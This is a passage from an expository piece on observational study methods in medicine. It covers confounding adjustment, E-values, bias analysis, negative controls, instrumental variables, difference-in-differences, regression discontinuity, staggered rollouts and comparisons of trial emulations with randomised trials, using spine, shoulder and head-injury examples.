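The table shows the weighted differences between the arms. Negative numbers favour surgery.

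| Surgery minus conservative care | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain (0 to 10) | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) | −0.3 (−1.3 to 0.6) | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.8) | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) |
| Leg pain, numbness and tingling (0 to 30) | −3.5 (−7.7 to 0.7) | −3.5 (−7.7 to 0.7) | −3.1 (−7.9 to 1.6) | −1.3 (−6.3 to 3.7) |
| Disability (0 to 45) | 0.7 (−2.8 to 4.2) | −3.3 (−6.9 to 0.3) | −3.7 (−7.4 to −0.1) | −1.1 (−5.2 to 2.9) |

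At six weeks, back pain had fallen by at least half in 48% of surgical patients and 17% of the others. Gugliotta and colleagues conclude that surgery relieves back pain faster but has no medium- or long-term benefit.

The first half of this is better supported than the second. At two years, the interval for back pain still includes a benefit of 1.2 points out of 10, proportionally at least as large as the 10 points out of 100 that SPORT found for bodily pain. Leg pain is usually the main complaint with a herniated disc, and leg symptoms favoured surgery at every visit, though never by enough to rule out chance. A study with 73 patients in one arm can easily miss a real difference. Surgical patients scored 3.1 points lower on the SF-36 physical scale at six weeks (−6.4 to 0.1). Higher scores mean better health, but the paper's text describes this as a better result for surgery.

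Gugliotta and colleagues find it reassuring that their results resemble those of randomised trials, but this is weak evidence that the weighting worked, because crossover would have made even a large benefit look small in those trials. The propensity model also left out how long patients had been ill, whether they were getting worse and what their scans showed. SPORT adjusted for the last two.

### Variables to leave alone

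Adjusting for more pre-treatment traits usually helps, but adjusting for a consequence of treatment can remove the effect the study is trying to measure. Suppose 80% of surgical patients are free of pain after three months, compared with 40% of the others, and the two groups are otherwise alike. In both groups, 90% of those without pain at three months are back at work after a year, compared with 50% of those still in pain. Overall, 82% of surgical patients and 66% of the others return to work. A researcher who adjusts for pain at three months will find no difference, because surgery got people back to work only by relieving their pain.

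Such an adjustment can also create a difference where there was none. Patients who still need opioids three months after an operation are probably an unlucky minority, while many patients in conservative care may take them routinely. If a researcher compares only patients on opioids, the surgical ones will tend to have worse backs, so surgery will look harmful.

The safest rule is to adjust only for traits recorded before treatment began. Li, Schuemie and colleagues followed this rule even with roughly 12,000 traits per model. They also removed instrumental variables (traits that strongly predict the choice of drug but have no plausible link to the outcome), because adjusting for them reduces precision without reducing confounding.

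### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

None of these methods can balance a trait that nobody recorded, but researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for a result.

Suppose a treatment has no effect on a bad outcome, but some hidden trait multiplies the risk of it by b. The trait is a times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones. If a share p of the untreated have it, then a × p of the treated do, and the treatment will appear to multiply the risk by

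(1 + (b − 1) × a × p) / (1 + (b − 1) × p).

This is largest when every treated patient has the trait, so that p = 1/a. The apparent risk ratio is then

ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the strength of a confounder's associations with treatment and outcome limits how much bias it can cause, even if it has many levels or combines several traits. For example, a trait that is twice as common among the treated and doubles the risk can by itself produce a risk ratio of at most 4/3, or about 1.33.

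The E-value is what a and b would both have to be, if they were equal, to explain the whole observed risk ratio RR. Setting a² / (2a − 1) equal to RR and solving for a gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 1.8, the E-value is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. A hidden trait could explain the result if it was three times as common among the treated and tripled the risk. If it was only twice as common, it would have to multiply the risk by nine. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first.

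VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, recommend also calculating the E-value for whichever end of the confidence interval is closer to no effect. In one of their examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk (confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The E-values are 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit. Breastfed children also had a lower risk of leukaemia (risk ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91), but the E-values are only 1.8 and 1.4, so a modest confounder could explain the whole association.

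An E-value can also be calculated for the lung cancer operations in the clone-censor-weight study. The weighted risk of death within a year was 17.4% with surgery and 28.8% without. The risk was therefore 1.66 times as high without surgery, which gives an E-value of 2.7. This is not very reassuring, because the fitness scores missed deterioration between diagnosis and surgery, which could easily be a stronger confounder than that.

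### Objections to the E-value

An E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it adds no information about the confounders in a particular study. A risk ratio of 1.8 always gives an E-value of 3.0, whether the researchers adjusted for two traits or 72. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that an E-value means little until someone compares it with the strength of plausible confounders. They also accept that several unmeasured confounders could together explain away an association even when its E-value is large.

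The worst case behind the formula is also extreme, because every treated patient has the hidden trait. If 30% of treated patients and 10% of the others had a trait that tripled the risk, the apparent risk ratio would be only 1.33, not 1.8. A low E-value can therefore make a result look more fragile than it is. The E-value is also a poor way to assess a known confounder such as smoking, because researchers usually have some idea how common the confounder is and the E-value doesn't use that information.

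People also misuse E-values. One paper on cannabis and cancer, *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis, cannabidiol*, calls them "expected values" and cites 1.25 as the threshold for a potentially causal effect. A risk ratio of just 1.04 has an E-value of 1.25, so almost any association would meet this threshold. VanderWeele and Mathur deliberately give no cut-offs.

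Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, surveyed how researchers use the measure. VanderWeele and Mathur report that 33 of the 87 papers surveyed gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval, and that only 34 named a specific confounder that might be missing. The median E-value for the interval was 1.49 in papers where researchers thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it likely to matter, so researchers seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from rather similar numbers.

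VanderWeele and Mathur reply that the alternative to E-values is often worse, since 52 of 69 comparable papers without them did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They would welcome a more thorough method, and they want journals to require some analysis of unmeasured confounding, because otherwise researchers may report E-values only when they are large.

### Putting a figure on the bias

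Quantitative bias analysis estimates how far a particular bias could have moved the result. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that the size of the measurement error can't be estimated from the study's own data, so researchers usually take it from other sources, such as studies that checked the same measurement against a more accurate one.

The researchers who studied formula feeding did not record whether mothers smoked. VanderWeele and Ding suppose that smoking is at most twice as common among mothers who don't breastfeed and raises a baby's risk of respiratory death at most fourfold. Smoking could then bias the risk ratio by a factor of at most 4 × 2/(4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6, which would reduce it from 3.9 to 2.4 (1.1 to 5.4).

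That is a limit rather than a best guess. If 40% of the mothers who used formula smoked and 20% of the others did, and smoking quadrupled the risk, the bias would be

(1 + 3 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.2/1.6 = 1.375,

and the corrected risk ratio would be 2.8. With 60% and 20% smoking and a sixfold risk, it would be 1.95. Formula feeding still looks harmful under both assumptions, but the size of the harm is much less certain than the original estimate suggested.

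Analysts can have a computer draw thousands of values from a plausible range, correct the estimate each time and report the spread, instead of picking a few scenarios. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications to estimate non-random sources*, a paper on pesticide research, recommends bias analysis most strongly for studies with narrow confidence intervals and only a few likely biases. The narrow interval makes such a study look more conclusive than it is. The result is only as reliable as the ranges the analysts choose, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose ranges that favour it.

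### Testing for effects that should not exist

Researchers can also look for hidden bias directly, using negative controls. A negative-control outcome is one that the treatment can't plausibly affect. If its rate still differs between treated and untreated patients after adjustment, something other than the treatment must be responsible.

Li, Schuemie and colleagues tested nine ways of matching, weighting or grouping patients by propensity score, using records of more than 11 million people starting treatment for high blood pressure. They compared pairs of drugs on 160 outcomes that none of the drugs should affect. A sound method should find a significant difference for about 5% of these outcomes, through chance alone.

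The best methods overall were pairing patients one to one and weighting after trimming extreme scores, and overlap weights also did well. Another form of trimming performed worst. It drops the patients whose treatment was most at odds with their score, such as metoprolol patients who looked like typical lisinopril patients. These patients often have the closest counterparts in the other group. Dropping them reversed the imbalance in irregular heartbeat, which then affected 22.5% of metoprolol patients and 28.9% of lisinopril patients.

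Researchers can also use the 160 results to correct the estimate for an outcome of interest. If a method often gives hazard ratios of 1.2 for negative controls, which are outcomes that the drugs cannot affect, then the same ratio for stroke is weak evidence of harm. Empirical calibration adjusts confidence intervals and p-values to account for the errors found in the negative controls. It removed most of the differences between the methods, but the worst method still differed from the others.

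A negative-control exposure is one that shouldn't affect the outcome of interest but has similar confounders to the exposure being studied. Studies of smoking in pregnancy, for example, use the father's smoking as a control. If low birth weight were as strongly associated with the father's smoking as with the mother's, the likely explanation would be something the parents share, such as poverty, rather than the effect of her smoking on the baby.

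Negative controls can detect only confounding that also affects the real comparison. In a study of back surgery, how much a patient wants the operation may strongly influence both whether they have it and their later pain score, but be unrelated to their risk of appendicitis. The study could find no bias in 160 outcomes like appendicitis and still produce a biased estimate of the effect of surgery on pain.

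## Can hospital policies, thresholds and rollout dates stand in for randomisation?

Surgeons at two similar hospitals may treat the same type of fracture in opposite ways because of where they trained and what their colleagues believe. An ambulance usually takes an injured person to the closest suitable hospital, so the place where the injury happened can largely decide whether they have surgery. The patient's own preference matters less if that hospital rarely performs the operation. A study that uses this kind of variation is a natural experiment, in which something outside the investigators' control assigns treatment largely independently of the outcome.

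Van de Wall, Stadhouder and colleagues (2023) call hospitals with opposite treatment habits "schools" in *Natural experiments for orthopaedic trauma research*. One of their examples compares four hospitals that treated fractures near the top of the upper arm bone. One operated on none of these patients and the other three operated on all of them. They argue that schools are worth comparing only if each could have provided the other's treatment had its surgeons believed in it. The hospitals should therefore offer the same level of trauma care and serve equally prosperous regions.

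They also want researchers to explain why patients went to one hospital rather than the other, and not to rely on a table showing similar ages and injuries in the two groups, because where patients are treated isn't random. One hospital may be next to a motorway, or ambulance crews may take the worst cases to the other.

### Admitting only the disputed cases

Some injuries get the same treatment everywhere, so patients who have them add little to a comparison of two surgical schools. To exclude these patients, researchers can ask a panel of surgeons from both schools to read each patient's file, without knowing which treatment the patient received, and say what they would have done. The study then keeps only the patients whose treatment the schools disagree on.

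*Clinical research methodology in spinal trauma patients* (Stadhouder, 2025) describes an early use of this method, on 636 people with spinal fractures at two Dutch trauma centres. One centre usually prescribed four to six weeks of bed rest and then a plaster brace. The other more often operated to stabilise the spine. The panel agreed about 446 patients and disagreed about 190, of whom 95 had had surgery.

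After an average of six years, the two groups had similar pain, disability and general health. But 71 of the 95 conservatively treated patients had started with no nerve damage, compared with 58 of the 95 surgical patients, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. Nerve damage predicted a poor outcome, so an unadjusted comparison is biased against surgery.

The panel also can't take into account anything missing from the file. Suppose a surgeon at the operating hospital judges a patient too frail for an anaesthetic and sends her home in a brace, but her file doesn't show this. She never enters the surgical arm, while equally frail patients stay in the other hospital's conservative arm. Confounding by indication can therefore remain after the panel's review unless each hospital gives nearly all its patients its usual treatment.

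The method excludes many patients, 70% of them here, and the result applies only to the disputed cases. That restriction is often welcome, because surgeons need an answer for those patients.

Hoepelman, Beeres and colleagues (2025), in *Let Us Agree to Disagree on Operative Versus Nonoperative Treatment*, compared three Dutch hospitals that prefer conservative care for fractures near the top of the upper arm bone with two Swiss hospitals that prefer surgery. The study recruited patients as they arrived, and a panel of three surgeons from each country reviewed 830 patients. A patient could enter the study if at least two of the three surgeons from the other country disagreed with the treatment given. This left 226 patients, 115 treated conservatively and 111 with surgery. Matching on age, sex, fracture type and other recorded traits gave 98 pairs.

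| Average score | Conservative care (Netherlands) | Surgery (Switzerland) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at 6 weeks (0 to 10, lower is better) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Disability at 6 weeks (0 to 100, lower is better) | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Patient's rating of the shoulder at 6 weeks (0 to 100, higher is better) | 40.9 | 51.4 |
| Pain at 1 year | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Disability at 1 year | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Patient's rating of the shoulder at 1 year | 72.1 | 83.7 |

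After adjustment, surgical patients scored 1.4 points worse (−6.2 to 8.9) on disability at one year, the main outcome. The researchers count 8 points as a difference that matters, so the interval rules out a worthwhile benefit from surgery on this scale but doesn't quite rule out a worthwhile harm. Surgery seemed to reduce pain in the first weeks. Hoepelman and colleagues also suggest that surgery may get some people back to work sooner, but there is little evidence for this, since the average time off was 4.6 weeks with conservative care and 4.7 with surgery.

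After a year, the Swiss patients rated their shoulders much higher than the Dutch patients did, even though their disability scores were no better. Surgery may have improved something that the disability questionnaire misses. But every surgical patient was treated in Switzerland and every conservative patient in the Netherlands, so any difference in physiotherapy, or in how patients in the two countries answer health questions, gets mixed up with the effect of surgery. Hoepelman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that Dutch and Swiss patients are comparable in this respect.

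A natural experiment is more convincing when the two arms live side by side. The Stanford MSE 125 course notes *Causal Inference II* describe John Snow's study of cholera in South London in 1854, where two water companies supplied houses on the same streets. Customers of the company that drew its water from a polluted stretch of the Thames suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 for the company that had moved its intake upstream. Because the customers were neighbours, differences in poverty and crowding can't easily explain this eightfold gap.

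### When hospitals only lean one way

Few hospitals give everyone the same treatment. Suppose hospital A operates on 80% of patients with some injury and hospital B on 20%, and that 62% recover at A and 56% at B. Like the gap between SPORT's randomised arms, the 6-point gap understates what surgery does. To correct for this, divide by the difference in the share operated on:

effect of surgery = (62% − 56%) / (80% − 20%) = 6/60 = 10 percentage points.

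Here the hospital is an instrumental variable, because it influences treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The table shows why the division works. It lists recoveries among 100 patients at each hospital, on the assumption that both receive the same mix of patients.

| Kind of patient | Number | Recover at A | Recover at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have surgery at either hospital | 20 | 10 | 10 |
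| Would have surgery only at A | 60 | 36 | 30 |
| Would have surgery at neither | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 56 |

The 40 patients would get the same treatment at any hospital, so all six extra recoveries come from the other 60. The effect among those 60, whose treatment depends on the hospital, is therefore 10 percentage points, and it might not apply to anyone else. Nobody can identify these patients individually, because each goes to only one hospital.

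A researcher who ignored the hospitals and compared patients by treatment received would find that 56% recovered with surgery and 62% without it. Surgery would look harmful because surgeons at both hospitals operate on the patients with the poorest prospects.

The calculation needs four conditions. The easiest to check is that a patient's hospital affects whether they have surgery. Patients at the two hospitals must also have the same prospects, which researchers can check only for recorded traits.

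The estimate also depends on the exclusion restriction, the condition that the hospital affects recovery only through the operation. Suppose A also has better physiotherapists, who help an extra 3 in every 100 patients recover, whatever their treatment. Surgery then accounts for only 3 of the 6 points, so its true effect is 5 points, half the estimate of 10. The error grows as the hospitals' operation rates get closer. If they operated on 55% and 45% of patients, the same physiotherapists would add 30 points to the estimate.

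The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Methods* recommends using theory, institutional knowledge and negative controls to rule out such alternative routes. As a negative control, researchers could check whether patients with a broken ankle, which both hospitals treat in the same way, also recover better at A. Alternatively, they could estimate the effect of A's whole approach. Van de Wall and colleagues count aftercare as part of the school, and the 6-point gap is a fair estimate of that combined effect. Dividing the gap by 60% would then make no sense, since patients at A benefit from the physiotherapists whether or not they have surgery.

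The remaining condition is that no patient would have surgery at B but not at A. Suppose 65% would have it only at A and gain 10 points from it, while 5% would have it only at B and gain 30. The recovery rates would differ by 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 points. Dividing by the 60-point difference in surgery rates gives an estimate of 8.3 points, which is less than the gain in either group. Surveys of surgeons can show whether many patients would have surgery only at B, but the outcome data usually can't.

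Random assignment can be an instrument too. In SPORT's disc trial, dividing the one-year difference in pain between the arms by the difference in their surgery rates gives an estimated benefit of surgery of 17.5 points, with an interval from about −14 to 49. Randomisation made the two groups more alike than grouping patients by hospital could, but it changed too few patients' treatment to give a useful estimate.

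### Bleeding around the brain

A head injury can cause an acute subdural haematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and its outer covering. Neurosurgeons agree that a patient with a large haematoma who is deteriorating fast needs an immediate operation. For many other patients, some surgeons operate at once and some wait to see whether surgery becomes necessary.

*Surgery versus conservative treatment for traumatic acute subdural haematoma* (van Essen, Lingsma and colleagues, 2022) built on this disagreement, using data on 1,407 patients from CENTER-TBI, a large study of brain injuries in Europe and Israel. The share who had immediate surgery ranged from 5.6% at one centre to 51.5% at another. The main analysis covered 1,160 patients at centres with at least 15 patients each. The instrument was how often a centre operated, adjusted for how badly injured its patients were.

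The outcome, measured at six months, was an eight-point scale from death to good recovery. The odds of a better outcome were 0.92 times as high (0.77 to 1.09) where centres operated on 23.6 more patients in every 100, so preferring surgery had no clear benefit.

Patients had similar predicted outcomes whether their centre operated rarely or often, which supports the comparison. But 19% of patients had a large haematoma at the quarter of centres least inclined to operate, compared with 34% at the quarter most inclined. The researchers adjusted for haematoma size, but given this difference, some centres may have operated more because their patients needed it more.

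The researchers had asked the centres about their policies before the study began, so no later patient could have influenced the replies. Centres that said they operated readily did operate more often. When the researchers used the stated policy as the instrument instead, the odds ratio was 1.05 (0.85 to 1.32).

Van Essen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Surgery vs Conservative Treatment for Traumatic Acute Subdural Hematoma*, repeated the analysis on 711 patients at 18 American trauma centres, where rates of immediate surgery ranged from 0% to 86%. The odds ratio was again 1.05 (0.88 to 1.26), this time for 22 more operations per 100 patients. When they compared individual patients by treatment, with regression and with propensity scores, surgery seemed to worsen outcomes. They attribute this to confounding that the adjustment missed, which is plausible because the surgical patients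 were much more deeply unconscious on arrival.

The American centres were less balanced than that explanation might suggest. In the quarter of centres least inclined to operate, 27% of patients had no health insurance, compared with 10% in the quarter most inclined. The researchers also lacked six-month outcomes for 194 of the 711 patients and had to use weighting to compensate.

Both results are also less precise than they look, because each describes the effect of a change in a centre's habits rather than the effect of an operation on a patient. If those habits affect outcomes only through the operation, dividing the logarithm of the European odds ratio by 0.236 gives a rough odds ratio of 0.70 for the operation itself. The interval runs from 0.33 to 1.44, so both a real benefit and a serious harm remain possible. The two studies are good evidence that operating more readily on borderline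 cases would not greatly change a centre's results, but weaker evidence about whether surgery would help a particular borderline patient. They do not justify withholding surgery from someone who is deteriorating fast.

### Before and after

If a hospital changes its policy for everyone on one day, researchers can compare patients treated before and after the change. Van de Wall and colleagues cite a hip-fracture study that compared 14,040 patients treated before a Massachusetts health reform with 9,445 treated after it, and they remark on how similar the two groups were. But a before-after comparison also assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the reform. That may be false even if the patients are similar, because surgical technique, staffing and record-keeping may all have changed in the meantime.

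The Stanford notes simulate a hospital that introduces a new discharge procedure after six quarters. Its average readmission rate falls from 19.35% in those quarters to 14.52% in the next six, a drop of 4.83 points. About 1.8 points of the drop come from a simulated national decline of 0.3 points a quarter, and the procedure itself reduces the rate by 3 points.

Regression to the mean is another problem, because hospitals tend to change things after a bad year. Imagine 100 hospitals that each average ten serious infections a year, with only chance variation from year to year. In a given year, about eight of them will record 15 or more, and those eight will average about 16. The following year they will average ten again. If all eight had bought a new disinfectant in between, it would appear to have prevented 38% of their infections.

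For patients who enrol at a low point, as many did in SPORT, a formula gives the expected rebound. If scores have the same average and spread on both occasions, and r is the correlation between a person's two scores, then

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average).

If the average pain score is 50 and the correlation between successive scores is 0.6, someone who enrols with a score of 80 should score about 68 next time without any treatment. To avoid mistaking this drop for an effect of the intervention, researchers can use several earlier measurements as the baseline instead of the one that prompted the intervention. A better check is to measure how much hospitals or patients with equally bad starting scores improve without the intervention.

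An interrupted time series uses many measurements on each side of the change, and lets the analyst account for a trend. A simple version is

outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change,

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The number b is the old trend, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. In the Stanford simulation, carrying the hospital's decline of 0.3 points a quarter forward gives an expected average of 17.55% in the later period. The actual figure was 14.52%, which puts the effect at about 3 points, as it should be.

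This works only if the old trend would have continued without the change. A second change at the same time, such as a new ward or a different definition of readmission, will look like an effect of the procedure. So will a seasonal rise or fall if the series is too short to reveal it. Analysts can test for these problems by pretending the change happened on some other date, by looking at an outcome it shouldn't affect, and by lengthening or shortening the period they include. They also need to allow for correlation between neighbouring months, since treating the months as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

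### Borrowing a trend from other hospitals

Another hospital that changed nothing can show what would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts its change from that of the hospital with the new policy:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before).

In the simulation, the untreated hospital's rate fell by 1.69 points, from 17.02% to 15.33%. Subtracting that from the treated hospital's fall of 4.83 points gives an estimated effect of −3.14 points, close to the true −3. The two hospitals don't have to start at the same level, because a fixed gap between them cancels out.

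The two hospitals do need parallel trends, meaning that without the policy both would have changed by the same amount. If the treated hospital had been improving by 0.5 points a quarter and the other by 0.3, the estimate would be wrong by 1.2 points over six quarters. Regression to the mean also violates this assumption if the treated hospital acted because of an unusually bad year and the other had an ordinary one.

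Trends can be parallel on one scale but not on another. Suppose readmissions fall by a tenth everywhere, from 20% to 18% at one hospital and from 10% to 9% at another. The relative declines match, but the first hospital's rate fell by one percentage point more. If that hospital had introduced a policy that had no effect, a difference-in-differences analysis of percentage-point changes would wrongly estimate that the policy reduced readmissions by one point.

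Researchers usually check the comparison by plotting outcomes at both hospitals for several years before the policy. If the trends already differed, the comparison is doubtful. Similar trends support it, but the hospitals could still have diverged later for some other reason. Researchers should also check whether the untreated hospital adopted part of the policy, which would shrink the estimated effect, and whether the policy changed which patients came.

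The simulated hospitals give a 95% interval of −4.27 to −2.01. This interval assumes that the 24 quarterly figures are independent, which is true of these simulated data but rarely of real data. A manager who joins the treated hospital in the month the new procedure starts may affect every later quarter, and collecting more quarters of data cannot separate the manager's effect from the procedure's. *Quasi-Experimental Methods* advises analysts to calculate uncertainty at the level where treatment varied, here the hospital, and warns that the standard method for doing so understates uncertainty when there are fewer than about 30 hospitals.

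When no single hospital has a similar history, synthetic control uses a mixture of several that does as the comparison. In the invented figures below, an even mixture of hospitals B and C matches A exactly for three years before A changes its policy.

| Readmission rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 19% | 17% | 13% |
| Hospital B | 24% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
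| Hospital C | 16% | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Half B, half C | 20% | 19% | 17% | 16% |

The mixture predicts 16% in year 4, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 points. With only three earlier years and dozens of hospitals to choose from, an analyst could find a mixture that matches A perfectly by luck and might not predict the next year's rate. A longer history makes this less likely. The method also doesn't work if A had the highest rate of all, because no average of lower rates can match it. The estimate is distorted if something unusual affects the rate at B or C in year 4.

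Analysts can check the result by leaving out each comparison hospital in turn, and by repeating the analysis on each hospital that changed nothing. If hospital A's gap is the largest of 20, chance alone would produce that about one time in 20, provided A was no more likely than the others to have an unusual year. If five of the other hospitals have equally large gaps, A's gap is not unusual.

### Just above and just below a threshold

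Some policies depend on a score. For example, a clinic might offer back surgery to patients who score 60 or more on a 100-point disability scale. Patients who score 59 are almost the same as those who score 60, but they don't get the offer. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers fit one line or curve to later outcomes among patients below the threshold and another among those at or above it, then measure the gap between the two at the threshold.

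Surgeons rarely follow such rules exactly. Suppose the share of patients who have surgery rises from 30% just below the threshold to 70% just above it, and the share who recover rises by 4 percentage points. The threshold can then be used as an instrument, which gives an estimate that surgery raises the chance of recovery by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. This estimate applies to patients who score about 60 and whose treatment depends on the rule, and the benefit for someone who scores 90 may be much larger or zero.

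The design assumes that outcomes would change smoothly with the score without the rule. This assumption can fail if doctors raise a patient's score from 58 to 60 to qualify them for surgery, because patients with sympathetic or persuasive doctors then collect just above the threshold. Researchers can check for an excess of 60s and a shortage of 59s, and for jumps at the threshold in age or previous illness, which surgery can't have changed. They should also check whether the same score entitles patients to anything else, such as extra physiotherapy, since that would violate the exclusion restriction.

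If the analyst fits the wrong curve, a sharp bend in the outcomes can look like a jump. The result should therefore hold when the analyst changes the shape of the curve or how close to the threshold of 60 a patient must be to be included, and there should be no jumps at thresholds that nobody uses. A narrower range makes patients more alike but leaves fewer of them. *Quasi-Experimental Methods* describes this as a general trade-off in such designs, where researchers can use less of the data when the source of variation is cleaner.

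### Rolling out in stages

When a health service cannot start a new programme in every hospital at once, the hospitals still waiting can serve as a comparison. So can users who have not yet received a new safety measure on an AI system. In a stepped-wedge trial, investigators randomise the order of the rollout.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | Old | New | New | New |
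| Hospital 2 | Old | Old | New | New |
| Hospital 3 | Old | Old | Old | New |

Even with a random order, the new programme's results come from an average of about five months later in the year than the old one's. If recovery rates were rising by 1 point a quarter anyway, a simple comparison of old with new would overstate the programme's effect by 1.7 points. Analysts therefore compare hospitals within the same quarter, or include calendar time in their model. Quarters 1 and 4 don't allow this comparison because all the hospitals do the same thing in each.

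When managers choose the order, the keenest or most troubled hospitals tend to go first, so the study must assume parallel trends, as difference-in-differences does. Researchers can check whether outcomes in early and late starters followed similar trends before the rollout. Whether or not managers choose the order, the results can also be biased if waiting hospitals adopt parts of the programme early, or if staff who know which programme is running start to recruit different patients.

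For years, the standard way to analyse a staggered rollout was a regression of the form

outcome = level for each hospital + level for each year + b × treated,

with b as the effect. It gives the right answer if the programme has the same effect everywhere from its first day, and trends are parallel. It can go badly wrong when the effect grows, as it might while staff learn. In this invented case, one hospital starts in year 2 and another in year 3. The programme adds 2 points to the recovery rate in its first year and 8 in its second, and nothing else changes.

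| Points added to the recovery rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hospital | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Late hospital | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The programme helps in every year that a hospital uses it, by 4 points on average. The regression gives b = −1.

That figure is the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early hospital gains 2 points and the late one gains none, so the difference is 2, which is correct. From year 2 to year 3, the late hospital starts the programme and gains 2 points, but the early hospital, now the comparison, gains 6 because its staff are getting better at it, so the difference is −4. The regression wrongly treats the early hospital's growing benefit as a trend that the late hospital should have shared. The average of 2 and −4 is −1.

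Neither a bigger sample nor a random rollout order would fix this, so a stepped-wedge trial can have the same fault if its analysts assume that the full effect is immediate. Analysts can avoid it by comparing each hospital that starts the new programme with only those that have not yet started, and by reporting the effect separately for each year of use. In this example, that gives the correct estimate of 2 points for the first year but no estimate for the second, because by then every hospital has started. To estimate the long-term effect, a health service has to keep some hospitals on the old programme for longer.

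## How often do non-randomised studies agree with randomised trials?

The most direct test of a non-randomised method is to try it on a question that a randomised trial can answer. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the researchers searched American insurance records for patients who would have met the entry criteria, compared those who took one treatment with those who took the other, and checked the result against the trial's.

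Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the results of the emulations and those of the randomised trials, where 1 is the highest possible value. Among the 16 emulations closest to their trial's design, the correlation was 0.93. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had picked trials whose drugs, outcomes and entry criteria could be found in insurance records. According to Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, the researchers also defined "close" only in retrospect.

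A high correlation also doesn't mean the estimates match. Suppose three trials find hazard ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their emulations find 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. On the logarithmic scale researchers use for such ratios, the correlation is exactly 1, yet every emulation exaggerates the benefit.

A stricter test is the standardised difference,

Z = (trial estimate − emulation estimate) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_emulation),

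where the estimates are logarithms of the ratios and SE is the standard error of each. If both studies estimate the same effect without bias, Z should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 |
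| Z between −1.96 and 1.96 | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

Of the 106 pairs, 22 differed by more than chance would readily explain, whereas chance alone would have produced about five such differences. The other 84 did not all agree in a useful sense, because a pair can pass this test even when its estimates are quite different. For example, if a trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10, and its emulation finds 1.00 with a standard error of 0.08, Z is −1.74 and the pair passes, although the trial found a 20% reduction and the emulation found no difference. The measure in the bottom row of the table can instead count two studies with almost the same estimate as disagreeing, because one result may be statistically significant and the other not.

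An emulation can also support the right decision even if its estimate of the effect is wrong. *Real-world data emulating randomized controlled trials of non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants* describes emulations of trials that had found newer blood thinners no less effective than warfarin, an older one. All the emulations agreed, but they also found the newer drugs to be better, and two of the estimates differed significantly from those of their trials.

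Most of these researchers already knew the results of the trials they were emulating. Wang and colleagues report that all the emulations in their review came after the trial was published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. A team that knows the result and has no registered protocol can revise its analysis until it matches the trial, or choose not to publish a mismatch. Wang and colleagues also cite a review by Hemkens and others, which covered observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to exaggerate the benefit, and their mortality estimates differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65). Foreknowledge may not fully explain why the emulations agreed better with trials, since the earlier studies did not necessarily emulate a target trial.

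### An average near one

Most observational studies are not careful copies of a particular trial. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, made a much broader comparison for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They gathered reviews that had asked the same question of both kinds of study, and for each one calculated

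ratio of ratios = risk ratio in the trials / risk ratio in the observational studies.

Across 34 reviews, covering 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies, the pooled ratio of trial risk ratios to observational risk ratios was 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15), though some reviews supplied odds ratios instead. All the outcomes were harmful, such as death, so 1.08 means that treatments looked slightly better in the observational studies than in the trials. If the risk ratio in observational studies were 0.75, it would be 0.81 on average in trials.

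The interval of 1.01 to 1.15 describes only the average. Toews and colleagues also give a prediction interval of 0.81 to 1.44, the range in which the figure for another review of this kind would probably fall. An observational risk ratio of 0.75 is then compatible with a trial result anywhere from 0.61 to 1.08, from a bigger benefit than the observational studies found to a slight harm. Each of the 34 figures is itself an average over many studies, so the disagreement for a single study could be even larger.

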